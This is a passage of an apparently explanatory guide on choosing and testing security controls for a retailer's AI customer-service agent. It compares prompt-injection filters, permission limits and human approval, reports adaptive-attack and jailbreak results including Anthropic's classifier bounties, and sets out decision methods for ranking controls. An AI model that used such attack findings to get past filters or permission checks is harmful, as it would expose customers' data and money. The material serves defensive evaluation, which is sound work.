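The five-country rule gave the retailer a provisional order for the controls, with tighter permissions first and the input filter last. The order depends only on how each control works, so the retailer still doesn't know how much of the £500,000 each one would remove. Before launch, the retailer can compare a control with an older one, examine its design, run it against a fixed set of attacks, let attackers adapt to it, or pay outsiders to break it.

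### Analogy and design

A team can reason by analogy, using an established control's record with other software as evidence that it will work for an AI system. Least privilege works because the software refuses a forbidden request no matter who makes it, including an AI agent. Isolation, which means running a program where it can reach only the files and networks it needs, also works for AI agents because, like least privilege, it does not rely on the program behaving well.

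The analogy is weaker when only the problem looks familiar. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) compares prompt injection with SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into an input such as a web form. Programmers solved that problem by fixing the structure of each command before adding the user's text, so that the database could not mistake the text for a command. Ordinary language has no grammar that separates instructions from data, and AI models learn to follow instructions wherever they appear. A supplier that promises to "sanitise" emails the way websites sanitise forms is therefore relying on a track record that doesn't apply. The retailer should ask why the older control worked and whether that reason still holds for an agent.

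Arguments from design start with where a rule takes effect. The retailer could write "never disclose another customer's details" into the agent's instructions, or make the database reject any request for a record other than the sender's. An agent may ignore the instruction. One of the IBM developers told Lee and colleagues that "the constraints [to the agent] are not really constraints". The database would reject the request whether or not the agent followed its instructions.

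Narisetty and colleagues apply a checklist from the 1970s to rules of this kind. The enforcing software must check every request, attackers must be unable to tamper with it, and it must be small enough for someone to verify. At the retailer, someone would check whether the agent can also reach customer records through a search tool or a weekly export, and whether its account can change its own permissions. It helps to ask the team what would have to fail for the harm to happen anyway. One bad judgement by the model is enough to defeat a written instruction, while defeating the database rule would take a software fault or a mistake in the rule.

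A sound design often covers less than a buyer assumes. An agent that is allowed to pay refunds can also pay false ones, and limiting its actions doesn't stop an employee from believing a misleading summary it writes. Some designs are secure because they keep the agent from doing useful work. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) reviews 41 defences and finds that 34 can't handle tasks in which the agent has to act on what it reads, and the whole job of the retailer's agent is to act on what customers write.

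Narisetty and colleagues work at LaunchSafe, which builds its security tools around rules enforced outside the model, so they have an interest in this argument. A reader can still check the reasoning without trusting them, which is harder to do with a test score.

### Why fixed tests overstate protection

A fixed benchmark runs the same prewritten attacks against every defence and reports the attack success rate, the share of attacks that achieve their goal. It is easy to run and repeat, and a team can reject a control that does badly, but a good score is weaker evidence. A filter may recognise the wording of well-known attacks without recognising hostile instructions in general, and a real attacker whose first email fails can write another. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 defences against attackers who adapted to each one. The attackers achieved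 success rates above 90% against most of the defences, although most had originally reported rates near zero.

Red teaming is testing a system by attacking it, and adaptive testing is red teaming in which the attacker knows the defence and adjusts to it. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) applied a mild form of adaptive testing to ten defences for AI agents. Its automated attacker was given the general types of defence but not which one it faced. The only feedback it received was whether each attempt worked, and it had six rounds to improve. The table gives results for four of the defences when protecting an agent that ran on GPT-4o-mini, an older and fairly small model.

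| Defence | Type | Success of fixed attacks | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | Filter | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| ProtectAI | Filter | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| DataFilter | Filter | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| DRIFT | Limits on actions, with a model checking for conflicting instructions | 2.6% | 6.4% |

With no defence, 52.4% of the adaptive attacks succeeded. Progent, which checks each of the agent's actions against permission rules, reduced this to 7.7%.

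Ma and colleagues also measured how many ordinary tasks the agent completed when nobody was attacking it. PIGuard and ProtectAI cut this number by a quarter to a half on every model, because they removed harmless content that the agent needed. Progent lowered the completion rate by at most 7 percentage points, while DRIFT lowered it by 18 points on GPT-4o-mini and 25 on Claude Haiku 4.5. CaMeL, which tracks where each piece of data came from, was the most effective defence overall, but it also lowered task completion the most on four of the five models. An attack success rate means little without this measure, since a filter that held back every email would stop every attack.

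A low attack success rate may also have nothing to do with the control. Only 0.3% of the fixed attacks worked on Claude Haiku 4.5 with no defence, so even a useless filter would have looked nearly perfect in that test. Anyone shown a benchmark score can check for this by asking for the score on the same test without the control.

Results for one agent may not carry over to another. PIGuard let through 28.0% of adaptive attacks on GPT-4o-mini but 4.6% on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The task also made a large difference. Attacks succeeded more often when the user let the material the agent was reading determine what it did, as in "do all the tasks on my to-do list". On tasks like that, each of the three filters in the table let through between 46% and 54% of adaptive attacks on the GPT-4o-mini agent, while Progent let through at most 11%. "Deal with this customer's email" is a similar request, so the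 retailer should expect a filter to perform worse than its average score.

Some of Ma's co-authors had worked on PIGuard, DRIFT and a third defence in the comparison, although PIGuard did poorly. A determined attacker might put in far more effort than six rounds of automated attempts, so 28.0% is not an upper limit.

An attack that a supplier calls "adaptive" can be very weak. Narisetty and colleagues ran their own test of Progent on a small open model. Without Progent, 25.8% of the attacks succeeded. With it, the standard attack succeeded 4.2% of the time and their adaptive attack 2.6%. Their adaptive attack was probably weak, since it did worse than the standard one, and they acknowledge this possibility. Progent also reduced the share of tasks the agent completed while under attack from 45.2% to 27.1%, and each task needed about 15 times as many model calls. They had used the same small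 model to write Progent's rules, which may explain part of the drop in completed tasks.

The retailer should therefore ask how much the attacker knew and how many attempts it had. Narisetty and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.5 in coding tasks, where adaptive attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. At ten hostile emails a week, the retailer's agent would face a hundred attempts in ten weeks, though probably from attackers who don't share what they learn.

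Suppliers may have an honest reason for offering only results from fixed attacks. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) does not include adaptive attack results for its full set of tests, because each case requires repeated attempts against the installed defence. A retailer that can't afford a full adaptive test could commission one that covers only its two worst outcomes, a disclosed record and a false refund.

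### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic has published more about its Constitutional Classifiers than most developers have about any single control. These AI models screen what users send to Anthropic's Claude models and what Claude writes back. They are meant to stop jailbreaks, in which a user tries to get information that the model should refuse to give, in this case about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The results can't be used to estimate how well the retailer's filter would work, because the attacker here is the user and the method isn't prompt injection. But they show how the evidence for a control can change as testing continues.

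Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, began with a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for finding flaws. They invited 405 people, and about 183 actively took part. They offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that gets detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions, but nobody found one.

The team then built a version that needed less compute and refused far fewer harmless requests, and tested it with automatically generated attacks. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a third version, which followed in January 2026. It runs a check on Claude's internal activity in every conversation, using very little compute, and passes suspicious conversations to a stronger classifier that reads both sides of the exchange.

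| Version | Result under attack | Refusals in ordinary traffic | Extra computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype | No universal jailbreak in more than 3,000 hours | About 44% of traffic | High |
| Revised, 2025 | 4.4% of generated attacks succeeded, against 86% without the classifiers | 0.38 percentage points more than without them | 23.7% |
| Production, 2026 | One high-risk vulnerability in 198,000 attempts | 0.05% of traffic | About 1% |

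The most impressive figures in the first two rows belong to different systems. People spent more than 3,000 hours attacking the prototype, which refused too many requests for Anthropic to deploy it. The low refusal rate came from its successor, which had faced only automated attacks at that point. A supplier could quote both figures together without saying anything false, so a buyer should ask whether every number comes from the version on sale.

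Anthropic then let the public attack a guarded model for a week in February 2025. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on it. Nobody got the model to answer all eight test questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The demonstration was easier than a real attack because participants could use an automatic grader to see whether an answer was detailed enough to count, and because Anthropic did not update the classifiers as weaknesses came to light. Even so, the week of public testing produced a universal jailbreak, which the two-month bounty had not.

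When Cunningham and colleagues later retested the older design, red teamers found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts. They counted a vulnerability as high-risk if it got answers to more than five of the eight questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. Four of the 13 worked on all eight questions.

The 2026 version is clearly cheaper to run, but the evidence that it is harder to break is less certain. Even if the new system were no better than the old one, testers would have had about a 12% chance of finding at most one vulnerability in 198,000 attempts, assuming the attempts were independent. Expert attackers outside the bounty programme also found universal jailbreaks in an intermediate version, although they needed automated tools and a lot of effort.

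The size of the improvement in refusals depends on the baseline. Anthropic describes the final version's 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop from the original system's 0.38%. But when Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the original design for their own tests, it refused 0.073% of traffic, and measured against that rate the drop is about a third. Two of their intermediate versions refused less traffic than the final one.

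Attackers can get through a control without winning the bounty. In nine of the 113 reports from the first programme, they obtained answers to more than six of the ten questions at half the full detail, though Sharma and colleagues think many of these attacks exploited the grading more than they defeated the classifiers. A buyer should therefore ask what counted as a win, who took part and who judged the results. Anthropic set the rules of its own programmes, but it also had outside organisations, including the UK's AI Security Institute, attack versions of the system. Buyers of similar products would do well to ask for such findings.

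### Testing controls singly and in combination

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for companies that develop advanced AI, recommends in its report on safeguards that controls be tested both individually and together. Individual tests show which control is weak, so the team can fix it early. Testing the controls together shows how the system is likely to behave in use, and can reveal failures that occur even when each control works on its own.

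Anthropic's first bounty exposed a failure of the second kind. In one report that first looked like a universal jailbreak, the classifier had correctly flagged the output, but the surrounding software briefly kept sending text to the user. A test of the classifier alone would have missed this. The retailer's equivalent would be a filter that correctly flags an email while the agent reads a second copy from another folder.

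Sharma and colleagues also measured what each part of the prototype added. On a sample of prompts from the bounty, attacks succeeded about 14% of the time against a model with ordinary safety training, 2% when an input classifier was added, and 0.5% when an output classifier was added too. The output classifier therefore stopped three-quarters of the attacks that got past the input classifier, which the combined figure alone would not have shown.

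How much a second control adds depends on whether it makes the same mistakes as the first. Suppose the retailer's filter misses half of the emails seeking a false refund, and an employee would approve half of all false refunds. If their mistakes are independent, a quarter of the attempts succeed. If the emails that get past the filter are the same well-written ones that convince the employee, half succeed and the employee adds nothing. Cunningham and colleagues saw a milder version of this when they combined two similar classifiers, which brought only a modest gain. Combining a classifier with the check on Claude's internal activity, which tended to make different mistakes, brought a much larger one.

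The Frontier Model Forum reports that many developers give their testers at least as much access as they expect real attackers to have, so the results are conservative. It also warns that internal teams know the system well but can share the organisation's blind spots. The retailer could follow this advice cheaply by giving a tester from another department the filter's documentation and a few days to try to get one fake customer's address out of a test copy of the agent.

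### Grading the retailer's four controls

A grade records how much a team knows about a control's effect, which is separate from how large the effect is. The retailer could use four:

- A: a track record from comparable real use.
- B: a design that the team can inspect, supported by adaptive tests of similar controls.
- C: adaptive tests of similar controls, with results that vary widely.
- D: analogy or reasoning only.

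None of the four controls gets an A. The ranges in the table below are the invented retailer's judgements, and each applies only to the loss named beside it.

| Control | Loss | Grade | Effectiveness | Annual loss removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tighter permissions | Disclosures | B | 80–95% | £320,000–£380,000 |
| Input filter | Disclosures and false refunds | C | 10–70% | £50,000–£350,000 |
| Human approval | False refunds | D | 30–90% | £30,000–£90,000 |
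| Logging with rollback | False refunds | D | 20–80% | £20,000–£80,000 |

The retailer bases its range for the filter on the tests by Ma and colleagues. The three filters in their table reduced successful adaptive attacks by 36%, 47% and 71% compared with no defence. The retailer sets its upper figure at 70% and its lower figure at 10%. The lower figure allows for real attackers trying harder than the automated one did, and for the retailer's agent doing the kind of open-ended task on which filters performed worst. More testing before launch could narrow the range, but a new model or new attacks could widen it again.

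The range for permissions depends mostly on facts that the retailer can look up. Its staff can list the records that the agent's account can open, limit its access to the sender's records, and confirm that the database refuses other requests. They can't remove the risk that an impostor will write in a customer's name and get that customer's details. If they judge that between one and four of the 20 expected disclosures would happen this way, the control would prevent 16 to 19, or 80–95%. The 80% figure should allow for attackers who turn to impersonation once the agent can no longer open other customers' records.

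Tests of Progent also support the grade. Progent reduced successful attacks by 85% in the test by Ma and colleagues, and by 84% and 90% in the two by Narisetty and colleagues. A model writes Progent's rules and can update them while the agent works, unlike a fixed limit in a database, so these figures are weaker evidence for the exact range than for the grade. The grade covers only disclosures. The retailer counts no benefit against false refunds until it has set a cap on payments.

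Human approval gets a D because its effect depends on what the employee sees and how many requests arrive. The Frontier Model Forum considers people better than automated checks at judging ambiguous cases, but slow and hard to scale. Narisetty and colleagues add that an attacker can target the person who approves. An employee who sees only the agent's summary of a refund is unlikely to notice that the agent has been misled. The retailer could test this before launch by mixing 50 made-up false claims into a normal day's queue and counting how many the staff reject.

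Rollback gets a D for a different reason. Reversing a payment is an ordinary banking operation, and a drill would show whether it works. But if everyone in the drill knows which payment to reverse, it can't measure how soon staff would notice a false one. It would be better to hide a few false refunds among the test payments and leave staff to find them.

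## Ranking controls when their effect is a guess

The retailer has a range for each control's effect and a grade for the evidence behind it, but still has to decide which controls to buy. Reid and colleagues tell organisations to weigh their exposure to a risk, the cost of each control and how well the control suits the use, but they don't explain how.

When the retailer asks for quotes, its ranges change, because each quote describes a particular version of the control. The quoted permission limits still let the agent open accounts linked to the sender's, so they prevent fewer disclosures than the strictest version would, but they also cap payments. The quoted filter scans the agent's replies as well as incoming email, which raises both ends of its range. The range for approval is lower because staff would have to check every refund, often in a hurry. A drill has narrowed the range for rollback,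 and alerts from the log let staff stop some attacks before they reach a second customer.

### Comparing benefit per pound

Without controls, the retailer expects to lose £400,000 a year to disclosures and £100,000 to false refunds. The table compares each control's annual benefit with its annual cost.

| Control | Cost | Disclosure loss removed | Refund loss removed | Total removed | Benefit per £1 (low end) | Benefit per £1 (midpoint) | Benefit per £1 (high end) |
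|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input filter | £60,000 | 20–90% | 20–90% | £100,000–£450,000 | 1.7 | 4.6 | 7.5 |
| Permission limits | £80,000 | 60–80% | 30–50% | £270,000–£370,000 | 3.4 | 4.0 | 4.6 |
| Human approval | £70,000 | None | 20–80% | £20,000–£80,000 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.1 |
| Logging with rollback | £40,000 | 10–20% | 40–60% | £80,000–£140,000 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 3.5 |

For example, the filter's midpoint is 55% of £500,000, or £275,000, and dividing that by £60,000 gives 4.6.

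The filter ranks first at the midpoints but third at the low ends, behind the limits and then logging. Someone who saw only the midpoint column would choose the filter without knowing how much its lead depends on guesswork.

Approval ranks last whatever the true effects turn out to be, because at its best it returns £1.10 for each pound, less than any of the other three controls returns at its worst. The five-country rule had put approval above the filter, but that rule is based on whether staff can undo a harm and leaves out the price of the control. The retailer would spend £70,000 of staff time to protect against a £100,000 loss. It might do better to have staff check only the largest refunds, if those account for most of the money.

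The limits also rank above logging unless they are at the bottom of their range and logging is near the top of its own. The retailer is therefore mainly unsure where to rank the filter.

Benefit per pound favours cheap controls, which can mislead an organisation that is choosing only one. At the midpoints, the limits are worth £240,000 a year after costs and the filter £215,000. The filter costs £20,000 less, but the retailer would have to get £45,000 of benefit from spending that money elsewhere to match the limits. The ratio is more useful for spreading a fixed budget over many small controls.

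### Choosing one control by regret

Suppose the retailer can afford only one control this year. It could choose the one it would regret least. Regret here means the net benefit it loses by not having made the best choice, as judged once everyone knows how well the controls work. If V(x, s) is the net benefit of control x in scenario s, then:

regret(x, s) = (highest V available in s) − V(x, s)

The minimax regret rule, also called *least worst regret*, picks the control whose largest regret is smallest. *Least worst regret analysis for decision making under uncertainty* (2016) contrasts it with Bayesian methods, which also need a probability for each scenario. Planners have proposed the rule for decisions such as flood defences, where nobody can agree on those probabilities (Anderson and Zachary, *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, 2022).

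| Choice | Net benefit | When regret is largest | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission limits | £190,000 to £290,000 | Limits at low end, filter at high end | £200,000 |
| Input filter | £40,000 to £390,000 | Filter at low end, limits at high end | £250,000 |
| Logging with rollback | £40,000 to £100,000 | Logging at low end, filter at high end | £350,000 |
| Nothing | £0 | Filter at high end | £390,000 |
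| Human approval | −£50,000 to £10,000 | Approval at low end, filter at high end | £440,000 |

The limits rank above the filter. The retailer would miss out on £200,000 if it bought the limits and the filter would have been excellent, but it could miss out on £250,000 if it bought the filter and attackers got past it.

A simpler rule that compares only the worst outcomes would also choose the limits here. Anderson and Zachary explain why regret is usually the better guide. Every option can do badly in the same scenario, and the simpler rule then chooses based only on the small differences between options in that scenario. Regret subtracts the loss that no choice could have avoided. In their simulations of random problems with two scenarios and three options, minimax regret gave a slightly lower average loss than the simpler rule (0.329 against 0.343, where losses ranged from 0 to 1).

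But ranking controls by regret still involves guesswork. Anderson and Zachary point out that planners often replace arbitrary probabilities with an equally arbitrary choice of scenarios. The retailer's answer depends heavily on the low-end estimate for the filter. If that estimate had been 35% instead of 20%, the filter's largest regret would have been £175,000 and the filter would have ranked first. The two controls tie at 30%. Nobody has measured this figure, so whoever estimates it is in effect choosing the control.

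An option that nobody would choose can also change the result. Suppose another supplier offers a cheap filter for £10,000. If filters work well this year, it removes 94% of both losses and the original filter removes 90%. If attackers learn to beat filters, it removes nothing and the original removes 20%. The cheap filter's largest regret is £300,000, so the retailer won't buy it. But its performance in a good year raises the limits' largest regret to £270,000, while the original filter's stays at £250,000, so the original filter now wins. Anderson and Zachary warn that firms competing for a contract could exploit this. The retailer should drop options it would never choose before it calculates regret, and check whether the winner changes when it puts them back.

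Even the definition of regret matters. Zhang and Malacaria (2025), in *Dealing with uncertainty in cybersecurity decision support*, calculate it as a ratio, dividing the risk that remains under the chosen controls by the lowest risk that any choice could have achieved. By that measure the retailer should buy the filter:

- At worst, the filter leaves £400,000 of losses when the limits would have left £130,000, a ratio of 3.1.
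- At worst, the limits leave £230,000 when the filter would have left £50,000, a ratio of 4.6.

The filter ranks first because results close to zero score very well on a ratio. A cut from £2 to £1 has the same ratio as a cut from £200,000 to £100,000. The retailer's losses are in pounds, so it should compare controls by the difference.

Zhang and Malacaria prefer a third rule, which multiplies the risks left across the scenarios and picks the controls with the smallest product. In their simulations, this rule left less risk on average than minimax regret. It would also favour the filter (400 × 50 is less than 230 × 130). But that average treats all scenarios as equally likely, and an organisation that believes they are could simply compare expected benefits.

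The retailer can compare expected benefits without knowing an exact probability. Suppose the filter will perform at one end of its range or the other, and the limits will perform at the midpoint of theirs. The filter is then the better buy only if its chance of performing at the high end exceeds 57%, since 0.57 × £390,000 + 0.43 × £40,000 is about £240,000. People who can't say whether the chance is 40% or 50% may still agree that it is below 57%.

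### What a trial is worth

The retailer could also test the filter before deciding. It can find the most it should pay for a test by assuming that the filter is equally likely to be at either end of its range and that the limits are at their midpoint.

1. With no further information, the limits are worth £240,000 and the filter £215,000 on average, so the retailer buys the limits and expects £240,000.
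2. With perfect knowledge, it would buy the filter in the good case and gain £390,000, and buy the limits in the bad case and gain £240,000. The average is £315,000.
3. Perfect knowledge is therefore worth £75,000.

Health economists call this the expected value of perfect information. *How to Ease the Pain of Taking a Diagnostic Point of Care Test to the Market* describes it as an upper bound on what a health system should pay for more research before it adopts a technology. The value grows with the number of people or systems the decision affects, so *Modelling the cost-effectiveness of interventions to treat or prevent neuropathic ulcers* calculates it per 1,000 patients. If the retailer ran three similar agents with the same losses, one trial could inform all three purchases, and the most the retailer should pay for it would be £225,000.

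No real trial provides perfect knowledge. Suppose one gives the right answer 80% of the time, whether the filter's benefit is at the high or low end of its range. After a good result, the filter is worth £320,000 on average, so the retailer buys it. After a bad result, the filter is worth £110,000 on average, so the retailer buys the limits. The retailer's expected benefit with the trial is £280,000, which makes the trial worth £40,000. A trial that was right less than 57% of the time would be worth nothing, because the retailer would buy the limits even after a good result.

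The £75,000 ceiling also depends on the assumption that the filter is either very good or very poor. If every level of effectiveness between those extremes were equally likely, the ceiling would fall to about £32,000. The retailer also loses about £20,000 of the limits' net benefit for each month it leaves its agent unprotected while awaiting a result, so a two-month wait would cancel out the whole value of the 80% trial. It could avoid this loss by testing the filter on a copy of the agent while the limits protect the real one, or by keeping the agent switched off.

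Some uncertainty isn't worth paying to reduce. The range for approval is wide, at 20–80%, but a trial couldn't change which single control the retailer buys, because approval is worth at most £10,000 and the limits are worth at least £190,000. The same goes for logging, which is worth at most £100,000. Before paying for a test, it helps to write down which result would lead to a different purchase.

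### Controls that fail together

An organisation that can afford several controls can't just add up their benefits. At the midpoints, the benefits of the retailer's four controls total £755,000, which is more than the £500,000 loss they are meant to reduce.

As with the filter and the employee who approves refunds, a second control adds little if it makes the same mistakes as the first. The general formula is:

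P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed)

If two filters each miss 10% of attacks, the pair misses 1% when they fail independently and 10% when they miss the same attacks.

A filter that missed 10% would leave £50,000 of the retailer's loss. A second filter with the same miss rate would remove £45,000 of that if the two were independent, and nothing if they missed the same things. At £60,000, the second filter would cost more than it saved in either case.

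Two filters may share weaknesses because their developers trained them on the same published attacks or built them on the same model. Separate test scores won't show this, so the retailer should run the same 1,000 attacks against both filters and count how many get past both. If each filter misses 100 attacks and the filters fail independently, about ten attacks should get past both. If 60 do, the pair misses 6% of attacks, six times the rate expected if they failed independently.

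Controls that work in different ways are better to combine. At the midpoints, the limits leave £180,000 of losses. A filter that independently removed 55% of that would save another £99,000, for a net gain of £39,000. The filter would return £1.65 per pound spent as a second purchase, compared with £4.60 when bought alone. It would need to stop at least a third of the remaining losses to pay for itself.

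Even that estimate could be too high. If the filter mostly caught attacks that the limits would have stopped anyway, it might save as little as £15,000, all from false refunds. An organisation buying a second control should therefore rank the candidates by what each would add to the controls it already has. A single ranking that treats each control as if it were used alone will overrate controls that nearly duplicate the top one.

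### Optimising over an attack graph

Attackers often have several routes to the same target, and a strong control on one route won't help if another is open. An attack graph shows these routes. Its points are what the attacker has gained so far, such as control of a router, and its arrows are the steps between them. Each step has a probability of success, and each control on a step multiplies that probability by some fraction. The probability that the attacker completes a route is the product of the probabilities of its steps.

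Software can then search for the set of controls, within a budget, that makes the attacker's best route as hard as possible:

minimise over affordable sets of controls [ maximum over routes ( product of the success chances on the route ) ]

In a small example from Zhang and Malacaria, an attacker tries to reach a database directly or through a router, a workstation or both. The defender can use only two of four controls, which cut the attacker's chance of success at the steps they protect to 40%, 50%, 20% and 10% respectively. The best pair is the first and third, which leaves the attacker a 40% chance of reaching the database. The fourth control is the strongest, but the third is needed to protect the direct route, and pairing it with the fourth would leave the route through the router unprotected.

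A simple ranking by strength would have chosen the third and fourth controls and left the attacker certain to succeed. The method avoids this, and the size of the graph is not much of an obstacle to using it. Zhang and Malacaria report that an existing version can handle a graph with 20,000 points in under four minutes.

The probabilities are hard to find. *Optimal security hardening over a probabilistic attack graph* (2022) works through a similar four-control example but assumes that the first control leaves the attacker a 50% chance and the second 20%, which makes the second and third controls the best pair. Both sets of figures are unmeasured and only illustrate the method, but a real organisation would also have to supply numbers, and its choice of controls would depend on them.

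Malacaria and Zhang (2026) acknowledge in *Structured but Fragile* that nobody can observe the effectiveness figures directly, so nobody can check an "optimal" plan against real outcomes. The plan is optimal only if the assumed figures are right. Malacaria and Zhang also assume that controls act independently, so the problem of shared failure remains.

In their tests, Malacaria and Zhang start with expert labels of High, Medium or Low for a control's effectiveness and for the expert's confidence in that rating. They convert each pair of labels into one number, the fraction of the attacker's chance of success that remains. High effectiveness with high confidence becomes 0.1, high with low confidence 0.3, and medium with high confidence 0.4. A control that might be very good therefore always looks stronger than one that experts are sure is fairly good. An organisation that wants to avoid bad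 surprises might prefer the reverse order. Malacaria and Zhang cite their earlier work as evidence that using ranges instead of single numbers gives similar risk rankings.

Another approach is to carry the uncertainty through the whole calculation. *Uncertainty in Cyber Security Investments* (2017) replaces each single figure for effectiveness with a probability distribution and doesn't reduce it to an average. But for simplicity it assumes that every control is equally uncertain. If the retailer made the same assumption, it would ignore the main difference between the filter and the limits, which is how uncertain their effects are.

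The retailer may get more from drawing the graph than from solving it. On one route, an agent follows instructions in a hostile email, opens another customer's record, and sends a reply containing that customer's details. The filter and the limits both block steps on this route, but neither reliably stops an impostor who writes in a customer's name. The retailer can see this without estimating any probabilities, and so knows it still needs an identity check.

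### Selecting from a catalogue as a game

Léveillé and Jaskolka (2026), in *A Scalable Game-Theoretic Approach for Selecting Security Controls from Standardized Catalogues*, object that most optimisation methods need probabilities for attacks or controls that organisations are unlikely to know. Their method, which they submitted for publication in 2025, asks a security analyst for other inputs:

- a rating of each control's effectiveness at protecting the confidentiality, integrity and availability of each asset, from None (0) through Low (0.2), Medium (0.5) and High (0.8) to Very High (0.9)
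- the cost of each control, and any other controls it depends on
- a total budget
- an attacker profile, which lists the assets and objectives the attacker is expected to go after, in order of priority

A program then looks for the affordable combination of controls that best protects the attacker's first target. If several combinations tie, it picks the one that best protects the second target, and so on.

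Léveillé and Jaskolka tested this on a fictional Canadian military system with a budget of $950,000. Eight controls were compulsory and 39 were optional, which gives about 550 billion possible combinations. For an attacker interested mainly in the system's two interfaces, the program took 11 seconds to recommend 22 of the optional controls at a total cost of $940,000. For a different attacker, rating one control High instead of Medium changed the recommended combination by a single control. The program can try every rating that the analyst is unsure about, which is useful because it shows which of those ratings affect the recommendation.

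The method needs no probability of attack, but it treats the ratings much like probabilities of success. If two controls have ratings a and b, the program rates the pair at 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b), which is the formula for independent failures. Five controls rated only Medium therefore combine to 97%. One combination in the military example scores 0.99999 for the integrity of the sensors, which is more precision than ratings such as Medium and High can justify. The score is useful for comparing combinations, but an organisation shouldn't read it as a forecast that one attack in 100,000 will succeed.

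The attacker in this game is also less flexible than a real one, because the analyst guesses the targets in advance and the program chooses the best defence against that guess. In the attack-graph models, the attacker sees the defences and then picks the weakest route.

With a budget of £100,000, the retailer could afford either the limits alone or the filter together with logging. If the analyst expects attackers to go for customer records first, the limits rank higher at the midpoints, with 70% effectiveness against 62% for the pair. If the analyst expects them to go for refunds first, the pair ranks higher, with 78% against 40%. The strict order of priorities ignores that one loss is four times the other and that attackers might try both. Léveillé and Jaskolka recommend running the program with several profiles, which helps because the guess about the attacker matters less if a control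 appears in every answer.

### Asking experts to score the options

When nobody has figures, an organisation can ask experts to rate the options and average the results. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) does this for AI security as a whole, and explains its arithmetic in enough detail to show how much the arithmetic can matter.

Researchers began with five interviews and a list of 60 possible projects. At a workshop, 14 experts from industry, government and civil society added to the list and rated each project's importance from 1 to 5. Seven other experts rated how much effort each project would take. The researchers then searched public sources for existing work on each project.

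The researchers did not average the importance scores as they stood. They converted 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 into −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100, to match the descriptions that the raters had seen beside each score. Then they calculated:

cost-effectiveness = average importance ÷ (average effort × (existing efforts + 1))

The conversion can reverse a ranking. Suppose ten experts rate two projects. One gets seven 3s and three 5s, and the other gets ten 4s.

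| Project | Average of original scores | Average after conversion |
|---|---|---|
| Seven 3s and three 5s | 3.6 | 30.7 |
| Ten 4s | 4.0 | 10.0 |

The project that everyone thinks is good wins before conversion, but afterwards the project that a few people think is vital wins by a factor of three. If the experts meant that a 5 was ten times as important as a 4, the converted scores are right and a plain average would have been misleading. But the result then depends almost entirely on who gives a 5. With 14 raters, one person changing a 4 to a 5 adds at least 6.4 points to a project's average, which would have been enough to lift research on secure code generation from fifth place for importance to first.

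Gekker and colleagues acknowledge that the conversion may amplify extreme ratings and that a small group's results are sensitive to individual judgements. They use the original scale to report how much the experts disagreed, because the conversion makes even mild disagreement look very large.

The final rankings for importance and cost-effectiveness are very different. Developing permission frameworks for AI agents came third for importance, with a score of 46.00, but scored only 0.03 for cost-effectiveness. A hub for security documents and training materials scored 8.75 for importance but came first for cost-effectiveness, at 2.29. The combined penalty for effort and existing work must have been roughly 400 times greater for the permission frameworks than for the hub.

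The study ranks projects for the whole field, such as a national strategy for deterring theft of AI models. Its scores for permission frameworks therefore describe the work of inventing better ones, while the retailer only has to apply limits to one account. The formula also divides a project's value by the number of groups already working on it, which makes sense for a funder deciding where an extra project would add most. But other groups' work on a control is good for a buyer, because it may make the control cheaper and better tested. The ranking is therefore not a reason for the retailer to write a training document before limiting its agent's permissions.

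Some of the people who designed the study could gain from its results. Three of its authors work for Irregular, which sells red teaming and security assessments for AI, and two of them co-founded the company and hold shares in it. Irregular's researchers helped design the interviews and the workshop. Specifications for top-tier red teaming, which match the company's services, appear second on the published list of cost-effective priorities. Another author co-founded Watertight AI, which develops tools for overseeing agents and could benefit from the recommendations on permissions.

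Gekker and colleagues disclose all of this. RAND, which ran the study with Irregular, required a review by people with no financial interest in the recommendations. The reviewers received the full disclosure before they started, and RAND asked them to look for features of the method that could favour the authors with conflicts of interest. The review is a serious safeguard against a biased method, but it can't show whether the experts' guesses were correct.

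A retailer can avoid part of the problem by asking its staff for quantities instead of scores. For example, it could ask what share of false refunds a control would stop, at worst and at best. The answers fit into the table at the start, and someone can later compare them with what happened. If the retailer uses a scale from 1 to 5, it should calculate the ranking with and without any conversion. If the two rankings differ, the result depends on the choice of scale, and the experts need to discuss it.

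Labels can sway an AI model's scores for controls. Malacaria and Zhang had four models rate sets of controls on a six-point scale. A deliberately poor set scored 1.76 under a neutral name and 3.44 when they called it "optimal". The truly optimal set scored 4.82 under a neutral name. When they asked for numerical scores and didn't mention reducing risk, the mislabelled poor set scored higher than the optimal one in 71% of cases. Newer models have since replaced some of those they tested, so the size of the effect may have changed. A team can guard against it by removing labels such as "recommended option" before a person or a model rates the plans.

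## Accepting the risk that remains

A ranking shows the retailer which controls to buy first, but not whether the agent is safe enough to run. Even if the retailer spends £120,000 a year on permission limits and logging with rollback, someone still has to decide whether the remaining losses are acceptable.

If the two controls act independently, each removes its share of what the other leaves:

| Loss | Without controls | Both at the low end | Both at the high end |
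|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosures | £400,000 | × 0.4 × 0.9 = £144,000 | × 0.2 × 0.8 = £64,000 |
| False refunds | £100,000 | × 0.7 × 0.6 = £42,000 | × 0.5 × 0.4 = £20,000 |
| Total | £500,000 | £186,000 | £84,000 |

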